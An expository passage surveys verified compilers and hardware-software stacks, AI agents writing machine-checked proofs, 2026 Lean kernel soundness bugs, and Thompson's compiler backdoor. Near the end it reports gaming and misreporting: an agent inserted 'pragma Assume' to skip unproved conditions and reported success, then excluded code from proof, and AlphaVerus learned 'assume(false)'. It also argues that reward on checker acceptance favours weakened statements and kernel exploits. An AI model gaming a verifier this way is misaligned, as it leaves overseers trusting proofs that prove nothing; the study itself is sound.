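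CompCert's register allocator also works this way. RTL has unlimited registers and a processor has only a few, so the allocator must decide which values can share a register without overwriting one that the program still needs. Good allocation requires elaborate heuristics. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides, points out that checking an allocation and proving the checker correct is much easier than proving a precise specification of the allocator. However, checking takes time in every compilation, and a checker may reject a correct translation that it cannot recognize.

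One can also validate the output of an unverified compiler. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, prefers doing this with GCC, the GNU compiler, to using CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé report his argument that CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's Isabelle proofs and that CompCert may make different assumptions about C. Monniaux and Six note that developers did adapt seL4 for CompCert, but the resulting code was too slow.

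### Where the bugs were

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues published a study of bugs they had found in C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. A tester compiles each program with different compilers, runs the compiled versions and checks whether their outputs differ. Monniaux and Six report that CompCert did not have the errors in optimizing intermediate code that are common in other compilers. The errors that the study did find in CompCert were in the parts without proofs. For example, an early version generated addresses with offsets too large for the PowerPC processor, and the assembler rejected the code.

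Monniaux and Boulmé examined CompCert's later record, including two research versions of the compiler, and found the same pattern. None of the problems were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, where unproved OCaml code expands some assembly instructions and prints them all as text. Some of the errors they describe are:

| Where | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| reading the C program | `sizeof` referred to the wrong one of two arrays with the same name | an array of 3 bytes instead of 4 |
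| printing | some multiply-and-add instructions had their inputs in the wrong order | wrong code without warning |
| printing, in a research version | "nand" instructions came out as "and" | wrong code, which random testing found |
| expanding a memory copy | an incorrect test for shared registers, on four processor families | wrong code without warning |
| assembly semantics | lists of the registers that some instructions overwrite were incomplete | no wrong code at the time |

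The last error is the most instructive, because the proofs depended on those lists. Some of the instructions overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, but the semantics omitted this. CompCert happened to save that register on the affected processors. If someone had added a common optimization that skips saving it in functions that call no others, every proof would still have succeeded, but those functions could have returned to the wrong place.

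According to Monniaux and Boulmé, CompCert's bug count is many orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. The count alone is weak evidence, since larger compilers with more users collect more bug reports. The location of the bugs is better evidence, because CompCert's verified part contains most of the complicated algorithms.

CompCert's trusted base also includes Rocq's kernel, the extraction to OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and the assembler and linker that turn CompCert's printed output into a program. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq's kernel. Calls to unproved OCaml routines are a subtler risk. Rocq's logic treats each routine as a function that always gives the same answer for the same input, but an OCaml routine can count its calls and answer differently each time. Monniaux and Boulmé show a small program for which Rocq proves that a value is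 true but the extracted code returns false. They think this is unlikely to happen in CompCert, and they know of no CompCert bug caused by extraction or by axioms that connect to OCaml code.

They conclude that researchers devote much attention to removing such axioms and the extractor from the trusted base, while the actual bugs need ordinary remedies, such as systematically testing the printing of every instruction. They would give priority to checking CompCert's description of assembly language against real processors.

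### In a nuclear control system

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a toolchain at the nuclear reactor builder Framatome that combines validation with verified compilation. TELEPERM XS runs reactor protection systems, which shut a reactor down safely. Engineers draw diagrams in which signals connect blocks such as adders and switches. A generator translates the diagrams into C, a separate program checks the C code against the diagrams, and CompCert then compiles the C code for an Arm processor.

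The checking program confirms that the C code contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram. It also checks the order of the calls. If a signal runs from an adder to a multiplier, the code must call the adder first. Blocks that do not depend on each other can run in either order, so the checker accepts more than one sequence. Framatome requires that the checker and the generator share no source code, since a bug in shared code could cause an error in the generator and hide it from the checker. This separation is sensible, but it gives a weaker guarantee than the machine-checked proof of the checker for CompCert's register allocator.

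The generated code also exposed a weakness in CompCert. Each signal is a small C structure, so the program contains long runs of structure copies. CompCert keeps each copy as a single built-in operation through its passes. No optimization touches this operation, and unproved code expands it at the end. Monniaux and Boulmé's four-processor bug was in this expansion. In a research version of CompCert, Berard and Kreckel added an unproved routine that merges neighbouring copies, with a verified checker for its results. They also wrote a fully proved pass that expands the copies into ordinary instructions. This change was meant to speed up the code, but it also shrinks the trusted base.

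### Compiler proofs by AI agents

A developer who adds an optimization to CompCert also has to extend the proof, which discourages improvements. In 2026, researchers began using AI agents for this work.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to prove correct a pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language. The pass gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x) in f(y)". Human experts had spent several months proving a related pass correct, one that makes every function hand its result to an explicit continuation. They could not use an ordinary simulation because, after some source steps, the compiled code reaches a state slightly beyond the translation of the new source state and would have to run backwards to match it. They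 instead used a looser relation between programs that give related results.

The agent adapted their technique and wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours, compared with 5,300 lines for the earlier proof. (The paper's introduction gives lower counts, about 6,000 and 4,200.) People guided it in ordinary language and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof. One of them had previously tried the proof by hand and set it aside because it was complex and time was short. The theorem covers only source programs that terminate. The agent found that the earlier argument for programs that run forever does not carry over, and proved a counterexample.

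Wang and colleagues attempted a much larger project with CompCert4Lean, their translation of CompCert's verified core into Lean. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. They first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared these with the originals, because a translation can lose the content of a theorem and still compile. This review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens. The agents then worked on 4,908 proof obligations. Automated runs brought the number completed to 4,437, and sessions guided by the human expert finished the other 471. The expert sent 1,071 messages over six weeks, only three of which proposed a technical direction.

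Both projects started from finished human proofs, so they are good evidence that agents can adapt large proofs quickly, but weaker evidence that agents can write a compiler proof from scratch.

The Lean theorem relates the compiler to Lean's version of the C semantics, and nobody has proved that this version matches the Rocq one. Wang and colleagues tested the match instead. For all 18,807 programs that they could compare with optimization on, the two compilers produced identical RTL after each of nine stages. They also deliberately introduced errors into seven of the passes, and the comparison detected every error. But they acknowledge that such tests would miss a rule in the Lean semantics that made too many C programs undefined. The escape clause would then apply to more programs, so the theorem would guarantee less even though the compiler behaved as before.

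On 29 small test programs, code from CompCert4Lean took 0.4% longer to run than code from CompCert. Code from GCC ran in about 20% less time than code from CompCert. CompCert4Lean takes about twice as long as CompCert to compile a program.

Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the compiled programs faster in each version while keeping the correctness theorem. Compared with the original CompCert, running time on the small programs fell by 11.7% with the Lean compiler and by 2.3% with the Rocq one. On ten inputs from a standard benchmark suite, it fell by 6.9% and 2.2%. In Lean, the agent added three optimizations with proofs. One of them swaps neighbouring instructions that do not depend on each other. After the original and optimized programs have each executed the first instruction of the pair, their registers hold different values, so the simulation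 has to track the difference until both programs have executed both instructions.

Part of the Lean gain was already present in the version the agent started from, and the agent tuned its changes on the programs used to measure them. Wang and colleagues ran only one campaign for each model and compiler, so they cannot tell whether Lean itself, the code layout or chance explains the difference. Two other models also did better in Lean on the small programs, but one of them, Kimi K3.1, did slightly better in Rocq on the benchmark suite.

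## Joining proofs from source code to processor

CompCert's theorem ends at assembly language. For the program to run, an assembler has to turn the assembly code into machine code, an operating system has to load it and handle its input and output, and a processor has to carry out the instructions. A theorem about the running computer needs a proof for each of these layers, and the proofs have to fit together. Computer scientists call a system with such proofs for every layer a verified stack.

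Software and hardware meet at the instruction set, which defines the instructions that a processor accepts and the effect of each one on registers and memory. For the array sum, a complete chain needs five theorems:

| Theorem | For the array sum |
|---|---|
| The application meets its specification | Every run that the C semantics allows finishes and returns T(n). |
| The compiler preserves meaning | The machine code does only what the C semantics allows. |
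| The operating system provides its services correctly | If the program reads the array from a file, the system's code puts the right numbers in memory and leaves the rest of the program's memory alone. |
| The machine code runs as the instruction set defines | With the code in memory, the instruction set's rules lead step by step to the behaviour in the compiler's theorem. |
| The circuit implements the instruction set | The circuit's registers and memory go through the states that those rules require. |

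### How two theorems combine

Let s be the source program, c the compiled code, and Spec the set of behaviours that the specification permits. Write B(p) for the set of behaviours that the formal semantics allows for a program p, and X ⊆ Y if everything in X is also in Y. The application theorem and the compiler theorem are then

B(s) ⊆ Spec and B(c) ⊆ B(s).

Every behaviour of c is in B(s), and everything in B(s) is in Spec, so B(c) ⊆ Spec. The compiler theorem also requires that s cannot go wrong, which the application proof must establish. B(s) does not appear in the conclusion, so the semantics of C is no longer part of the trusted base, just as CompCert's intermediate languages are not.

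This works only if B(s) is the same set in both theorems. Suppose the application proof uses a simpler semantics B′, in which addition never wraps round, and Spec requires the true total. Then B′(s) ⊆ Spec is true. The compiler theorem, which uses the real semantics where addition does wrap round, is also true. But the compiled program wrongly returns 0 on the two-element array from the first section, whose true total is 2³². Connecting the two theorems would require proving B(s) ⊆ B′(s), and the attempt would fail and expose the mismatch.

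If both theorems are in one proof assistant, its kernel makes this comparison, because two inclusions can be chained only when their middle terms agree. If the theorems are in separate tools, people have to make the comparison themselves. *A Proof-Producing Compiler for Blockchain Applications* (2025) notes that the widely used verification tools Why3, Dafny and F* compute verification conditions from programs but generally do not verify those conditions against a mathematical model of a machine.

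### The first stacks

The CLI stack of the late 1980s and early 1990s was an early attempt to join proofs from source code to processor. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a processor and two compilers, one for a Pascal-like language and one for a Lisp-based language, all verified in the Nqthm theorem prover. A manufacturer made a version of the processor, the FM9001, from a description in a special-purpose hardware language. J Strother Moore, one of the stack's main architects, called the source languages "too simple to be of practical use". The languages had no input or output, and the compilers could not run on the stack itself.

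The Verisoft project of the 2000s had a more complex processor, which worked on several instructions at once and could execute them out of order. Its Isabelle proofs did not cover the processor's description in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, because an unproved tool produced it. The project's compiler handled a language similar to a subset of C. Its developers proved the code generator correct but not the parser or the input and output.

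*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) summarizes the history of proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel. A proof published in 2009 established that about 10,000 lines of C meet the kernel's specification. Later work extended this result to the binary and added proofs about access control and the flow of information between programs. The result for the binary comes from validating GCC's output, which Heiser prefers to using a verified compiler. The highest-level theorem covers only the kernel, so an application running on it needs its own proof. The proofs go down only as far as the instruction set, and the developers list the hardware among their assumptions.

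### Counting words on a verified processor

CakeML is a compiler for a functional programming language, and its proofs are in the HOL theorem prover. Lööw and colleagues joined it to Silver, a simple processor that they designed and verified for the purpose. For one example, a program that counts the words in its input, they built the theorem in stages.

A translator turns a HOL definition of word counting into a CakeML program and proves that the program finishes and prints the right number.

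They ran the compiler inside the theorem prover, which produced the machine code and a theorem that this code is the compiler's output. Combined with the compiler's correctness theorem, this shows that the machine code either prints the right number or stops early with an out-of-memory error, having printed only the beginning of the right output. This result assumes that the code is loaded correctly and that system calls, which a program uses to request input and output, behave as modelled.

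*System calls.* This stack has no operating system, so Lööw and colleagues wrote machine code for each system call. They proved that the code writes the correct answer where the program expects it, leaves the program's private memory unchanged and returns to the right address. This replaced the assumption about system calls with the much weaker assumption that the program, the system-call code and an input of at most about 5 MB are in memory at the start.

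*Instruction set.* They then restated the result using only a function that maps each machine state to the state after one instruction. In the restated result, the machine eventually halts and stays halted, and its output is correct and complete if it reports success.

For every number of instructions k, there is a number of clock cycles m such that the circuit's state after m cycles matches the instruction set's state after k instructions.

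The last two results did not quite fit together. Suppose that the program halts at instruction 1,000. The circuit theorem matches instruction 1,000 to one clock cycle, instruction 1,001 to another, and so on. But an instruction takes several cycles, some of which the processor spends waiting for memory, and the theorem covers none of the cycles in between. It therefore doesn't establish that the output stays correct from some cycle onwards. Lööw and colleagues had to prove separately that nothing visible changes at any cycle after the program halts. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) covers the cycles between instructions in its main proof for a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an openly published instruction set). The proof includes "continuity properties", under which the processor's state does not change between instructions,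 and shows that the processor sends the same outputs to memory as the specification.

The final theorem is that the Verilog circuit, with the right memory contents, counts words. The method also works for a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler, which is CakeML's largest verified case study. The compiler can compile its own source code, and the theorem about it is that the circuit eventually halts with the machine code for the input program as its output, unless it runs out of memory. The compiler takes two or three seconds to compile a one-line program on an Intel processor and about four hours on Silver.

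Lööw and colleagues ran these programs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry can be configured after manufacture. Below the Verilog, the trusted base includes their semantics of Verilog, the commercial software that configures the FPGA, the chip and its memory. It also includes a Python script, running under Linux on a neighbouring processor, that loads the memory and displays the output. They used the script for convenience and could remove it. Before the work on Silver, anyone who relied on a CakeML program had to trust a whole operating system, the formal description of an ARM or Intel instruction set, and the chip that implements it.

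Joining the layers also exposed errors in theorems that HOL had already accepted. One of the compiler's assumptions about the starting state, about pointer alignment, was inconsistent, so no machine could satisfy it. CakeML's top-level theorem contained this assumption, and a theorem of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible. The mistake was easy to fix, but it was found only when somebody tried to prove that a real machine satisfied the assumption.

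CakeML's developers had also used the out-of-memory clause to cover checks that ran when a program started. The first programs on Silver failed these checks because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. The proof did not catch these mistakes because stopping at once counted as running out of memory, which the theorem permitted. The developers have since changed the start-up code so that it never ends a program this way.

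### Real devices and newer stacks

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, argue that the few earlier efforts had made the task easier by limiting interaction, inventing simplified instruction sets and using unrealistic input and output. Much of this applies to Silver, which was designed for CakeML and has its input in memory before the program starts. Erbsen and colleagues instead verified a controller that receives commands over a network and switches a lightbulb. Its application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor form one mathematical object in Coq, and the top theorem is that the whole system meets its specification. The proof extends only to the processor's description in Coq, and because the theorem is about functional correctness, it doesn't cover what the system's timing might reveal.

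Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) later verified a cryptographic server. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, they propose judging such work by how many layers it covers, how varied its tools are and how little tool code one must trust. The server's parts use different languages and very different proof methods. The theorem's top-level specification refers only to machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, on which the server's cryptography rests. The intermediate programming languages drop out, as B(s) did.

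AI agents have since shortened the work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a stack that Claude agents built in five weeks, directed by one specialist in formal methods. The stack contains applications, a compiler, a small multitasking system and a RISC-V processor design. Hickey describes the verification as link by link, and no single theorem covers the stack. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the circuit descriptions that Lean code generates. Equivalence checkers, which search for an input on which two circuits behave differently, then compare those descriptions with the Verilog and the Verilog with the final network of gates. Lean does not check these comparisons. In the version that Hickey analysed, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) came from the Lean code, and agents wrote the Verilog for the rest. The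 manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027.

Hickey attributes the break in the chain to the lack of a public, general-purpose tool for translating Verilog into Lean. That may already be out of date, since *Rtl2lean* (2026) presents a system that translates SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog, into Lean models, and reports 403 machine-checked theorems about six designs. But until somebody proves such a translator correct, it belongs to the trusted base, as the generator did in proof-carrying code.

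### Failures where proofs meet

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language suited to proof. The verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 verification conditions. For some components, such as a hash function, the proofs show that the code computes the correct result. For the network protocols, they mostly rule out run-time errors, such as reading outside an array.

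One of the programs implements SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Both ends of a connection compute their encryption keys by hashing four items in an order set by a public standard: a shared secret K, a value H computed from the opening messages, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent's code put X before H. GNATprove proved every condition, and the opening exchange succeeded because that stage depends on H, not the derived keys. OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, then could not read the first encrypted packet. The standard's rule for computing keys was the interface between the two programs, but no theorem contained a definition of it.

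Other links between proofs depended on code that GNATprove doesn't examine. Philipp kept network connections and the source of random numbers outside SPARK, behind wrappers with stated contracts. GNATprove checks the calls against each contract, but not whether the wrapper's code meets it. The agents also created gaps. In an early version of one component, the agent could not prove some conditions, so it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent used a setting to exclude code from proof in many places. Because that setting has legitimate uses, Philipp relies on human review instead of an automatic ban.

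An unverified compiler, GNAT with GCC, produced the machine code. The defects that Philipp describes in detail all came from requirements that were unspecified or wrongly specified, not from the compiler. Tests against independent software or published examples found them.

### Why a correct program can leak secrets

All the theorems so far are refinements, meaning that the implementation does only what the specification allows. Refinement preserves any property that one can check by looking at a single run, such as "the output is the right total". Secrecy is different because checking whether a program reveals a secret requires comparing runs in which the secret differs.

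Suppose an email server's specification says that when an employee asks for their messages, the server returns all of them in any order. The specification leaves the order open because it is fastest to return messages in the order in which they are stored on disk. But a server could return an employee's two messages as M, N if the boss's inbox contains the word "layoffs" and as N, M if it doesn't. Both orders meet the specification, so a refinement proof succeeds, but the employee can learn about the boss's inbox from the order. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to reveal more than 21 bits of the boss's mail per request.

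Let e be the employee's inbox and b the boss's. Refinement requires:

for every e and b, answer(e, b) is an ordering of e.

Secrecy requires a property called noninterference:

for every e, b and b′, answer(e, b) = answer(e, b′).

The leaking server has the first property but not the second.

One solution is to remove the freedom and require, say, the order of arrival. This is reasonable for an email server. For a compiler or a processor, it would rule out most optimizations, because the specification would prescribe one exact output or one exact timing. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, keep the freedom but restrict what the choice may depend on. Applied to the email server, their condition is:

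there is a function f such that, for every e and b, answer(e, b) = f(e), and f(e) is an ordering of e.

The difference is in the order of the quantifiers. In the refinement condition, the server chooses an ordering after e and b are fixed, so the choice can depend on both. Here the designer must choose one rule f in advance, and f never receives b. Sorting by date, size or sender all satisfy the condition, and the specification's author doesn't have to choose between them.

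The server can still leak information through its response time. If it searches the whole mail store for each request, the reply takes longer when the boss has more mail. The specification can include the running time in the answer, so that f(e) must determine both the reply and the time it takes. But two runs with the same answer and the same total time might write to memory at different moments, and another customer's program on the same cloud machine could detect the difference. These indirect leaks are called side channels, and a proof excludes only those the specification describes.

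A compiler can also introduce leaks, as the password example in the previous section showed. *The Jasmin Compiler Preserves Cryptographic Security* (2025) proves that the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, preserves cryptographic security. The proof uses a logic for comparing two programs and a new semantics for programs that make random choices or run forever. The compiler did not change, and the new proof reuses much of the old one.

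### A contract about time

A traditional processor instruction set defines the results of instructions but not how long they take. Cryptographers therefore write "constant-time" code, which keeps secrets out of branch conditions, memory addresses and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. The protection depends on assumptions about hardware that can be false. According to Lau and colleagues, HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, showed that processors can leak secrets even from constant-time code when they begin executing instructions before knowing whether they are needed.

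A leakage contract makes the assumption explicit by listing what the processor's timing may reveal for each instruction. For example, if a multiplier takes one cycle when either number is zero and n cycles otherwise, its contract lets the timing reveal only whether a number is zero. An addition must not reveal anything, and a load may reveal its address but not the value it reads.

The theorem about the processor is that if a program's permitted leakage, as the contract defines it, is the same for all values of the secret, then the signals that an attacker can observe on the processor's external wires are also the same for all those values in every clock cycle. Suppose a program multiplies a secret by 7. If the secret can be 0 or 5, the permitted leakage differs, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the programmer has to rewrite the code. If the secret can be 3 or 5, the permitted leakage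 is the same, so the multiplier must take equally long for both, and the proof would fail for a multiplier that was faster for small numbers.

Here the function f becomes a "driver", which receives only public information and determines things such as when a result is ready. Whoever verifies the processor must show that a suitable driver exists. Lau and colleagues use a second copy of the circuit as the driver and give it inputs reconstructed from public information. For the multiplier, this copy could receive 0 wherever the contract reveals a zero and 1 everywhere else. If the copy and the real multiplier always finish in the same cycle, the timing can depend only on what the contract reveals.

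The driver also helps catch leaks through the timing of interrupts, which are signals from outside devices. Processors may vary the instruction after which they respond to an interrupt. A processor that responded at once only when a secret bit was 1 would pass a refinement proof, because responding at once and waiting are both allowed. It would fail the proof in *Granite*, because the driver has no access to the bit.

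Lau and colleagues used this method on a processor that executes instructions speculatively and handles interrupts, input and output. They combined the processor proof with a verified analysis that recognizes constant-time code, and applied both to an encryption program, Salsa20, compiled with a standard toolchain. This gives one Rocq theorem about the program and the circuit. The leakage contract connects the two proofs but doesn't appear in the final theorem, so nobody has to trust it.

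The processor supports only some RISC-V instructions, runs one thread and cannot modify its own program. The theorem covers timing in whole clock cycles, so it does not cover attackers who measure power consumption or timing differences within a cycle. Lau and colleagues also trust the program that prints the design as SystemVerilog, and they have not connected the proof to a verified compiler.

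## What a checked proof still takes on trust

Each proof in a verified stack shrinks the trusted base, but no stack eliminates it. A kernel checks the proofs, and kernels have bugs. The program runs alongside unproved code and is often built by an unproved compiler. The theorem may also be weaker than readers think, so they may draw a false conclusion from a valid proof. All of these failures happened in 2026, mostly in work that AI systems produced or attacked.

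### Kernels that accepted a proof of False

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Because everything follows from False, people search for these bugs by trying to prove False. In a March 2026 experiment by Tristan Stérin, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug in Lean, which the Lean project fixed on 22 July. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious metaprogram (code that Lean runs while it processes a file) in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that automates the Lean manual's procedure of building an untrusted proof in isolation and comparing its theorem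 with a trusted statement.

The next bug got past comparator as well. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file skipped no steps, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to their own account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

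The fault was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their values. For example, we can define a tree as a node that holds a list of trees, so the definition of "tree" mentions "tree" inside another type, "list". To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, roughly a copy of "list" specialized to trees. If a type has a parameter that none of its values use, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it.

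An unchecked expression is dangerous because type checking stops a proof from treating one kind of data as another. Suppose that the first field of a type W record is a number, and the first field of a type C record is a proof of False. Nobody can build a C record, but W records are easy to build. An expression that reads the first field of a W record as if it were a C record would have the type False. Kumar's proof put a mismatch of this kind in the unchecked position. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that the exploit also needed two expressions with the same hash, a short number that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly.

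Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but a version one week out of date did not check which type a field belonged to, so it accepted the mismatch. The two bugs were unrelated, and the proof was built to exploit both. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

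More fixes followed in August. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel, including the two from July. They describe five of the twelve as soundness problems, two of which also affected users of comparator. The notes for Lean 4.33.1, from 21 August, add two more kernel bugs. The four cases with the most detail are:

| Fixed | What the kernel did wrong | Other checks |
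|---|---|---|
| 22 July | accepted certain definitions containing variables that nothing had introduced | comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | skipped unused parameters in nested types | comparator affected; an old nanoda accepted the same proof |
| 21 August | let the order of earlier questions change whether two expressions counted as equal | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 21 August | treated some propositions as data | nanoda accepted the false proof |

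The third bug came from a seemingly harmless shortcut. A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation. Lean's test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. It may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel kept a cache that grouped expressions it had found equal. Once a, b and c were in one group, the kernel also accepted that a equals c.

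This mattered because the kernel generates a function, called a recursor, that carries out induction over each inductive type. It builds the recursor's type in one pass and its rule for computing in another. A crafted definition made the equality test succeed in the first pass and fail in the second, so the type included an induction hypothesis that the rule left out. In the halving program, this would be like a step that needs the answer for m but receives only m. An OpenAI agent used this mismatch to derive False in two different ways.

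These bugs were in the kernel's implementation, not in the rules of Lean's logic. In each case the kernel skipped a check, or used a faster procedure that was supposed to agree with the rule, and the difference appeared only on an input that no mathematician would write. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a kernel is sound. The March experiment was also weak evidence, because the Collatz bug was already there when Claude found nothing. Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by that bug.

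### Unproved code around a proved program

The clearest test of what proofs do for ordinary software involved lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, Gopinathan asked a Claude agent to find bugs in the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code had proofs and give up. The agent used tools that detect illegal uses of memory, together with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times.

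They found no memory errors in the verified application code. They did find two faults elsewhere.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To make an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, where the extra 24 hold information about the array. It computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the total of 2⁶⁴ + 23 wraps round to 23. The program then reads up to n bytes into a space of 23 bytes and overwrites whatever lies beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives 2⁶⁴ − 1 as the size of the compressed data can trigger this.

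The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers, which had no theorems. This code passed on the size given in the header without comparing it with the size of the file. A small file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

Both faults lay outside the proofs, which fits CompCert's bug record. But the theorem that decompression reverses compression covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while a fuzzer mostly produces damaged files. The clean result on those files is therefore largely due to Lean's type system, which makes many memory errors impossible even in programs without theorems.

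A fault in the runtime can also affect the proofs, because the official kernel runs on it. The August notes describe a 32-bit counter of references to an object that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel could then keep using memory it had already released, and an attacker could have extended this into a proof of False. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so this bug did not affect it. Another fix concerned GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Older versions, including one used in Lean's portable Linux releases, had bugs that could lead Lean to wrong results in rare cases.

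### Thompson's compiler

A careful reader of the source code could have found any of the bugs above. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, used his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, to describe an attack that no one can find by reading source code. It works because developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so the old version builds the new one. The attack has five steps.

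1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. When the input is the operating system's login program, the compiler inserts extra code that accepts a password known to the attacker. The source of the login program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the rule.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the input is the compiler itself, the compiler inserts both rules into the output.
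3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the resulting binary, the executable file, as the system's compiler.
4. The attacker removes both rules from the source, which is now identical to the original.
5. Somebody later builds a new compiler from the clean source. The installed binary recognizes the source and inserts both rules again, so the new compiler also adds the back door to the login program and passes the rules on to its own successor.

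After step 4, no source file contains any trace of the attack. The same method would work on a proof assistant, with the kernel as the target instead of the login program. The first rule would make the kernel accept any proof of a theorem with a certain name. Neither reading the kernel's source nor proving a theorem about that source would reveal the rule.

David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler with a different origin. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary came from that source, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final binary must match the suspect one bit for bit. A binary with Thompson's rules won't match unless the second compiler contains the same rules.

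Another defence is to run the compiler inside a theorem prover, as CakeML's developers did, because a hidden rule in the machine code would contradict the theorem about that code. This requires trusting the prover, which was itself built by a compiler.

Someone who wants to deceive a Lean user has easier options. A Lean file can contain code that changes how Lean reads the rest of the file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a post signed by Max and Thomas, points out that this code can even replace Lean's handling of theorem declarations. The source could then show one theorem while Lean proves another. This is why comparator exports the finished proof as plain data and never loads the untrusted file's compiled output.

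### Empty and altered statements

No kernel can tell whether a statement is the one somebody had in mind. (Whether that statement captures what people want is a further question.)

When Wang and colleagues ported CompCert to Lean, the translated statements built without errors, but the first audit against the Rocq original found 1,091 that the translation had reduced to True, the proposition that is true by definition. Every correct kernel will accept a one-word proof of such a statement, whatever the theorem is called. The team needed eleven broad rounds of review to repair the definitions and statements, and only then began proving theorems on a large scale.

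Mistakes in the other direction are easier to notice. According to one theorem about floating-point numbers, any number in standard form fits a format with a given precision and exponent limit if it is below 2 to the power of that limit. The original assumes that the precision is positive and smaller than the limit, but the Lean translation omitted both assumptions. The agents that tried to prove the translated theorem found a kernel-checked counterexample with precision 2 and limit 1. The number 1 is in standard form and below 2¹ = 2, but the test for whether it fits the format requires 0 ≤ −1, which is false.

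A statement that is too strong may be false, in which case no proof will succeed, but one that is too weak is easier to prove than the right one, so the proof work doesn't reveal the mistake. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) describes a particularly insidious bug of this sort, in which a language model rewrites a problem into an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent.

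Mistakes like these can happen by accident, but AI systems will arguably make them more often than chance would suggest. A person who formalizes a theorem makes errors more or less at random, and many of those errors make the proof fail. If training rewards a system whenever a checker accepts its output, the system gets the same reward for proving a hard theorem, weakening the statement, adding a convenient axiom or exploiting a kernel bug. Training favours whichever of these is easiest to reach. As the system gets better at finding proofs, it may also get better at finding gaps in the checker.

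In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system whose model learned to write `assume(false)`. This statement tells the verifier to assume a contradiction, so every later condition succeeds. In another system, AutoVerus, filters rejected 12% of the proposed proofs as unsafe.

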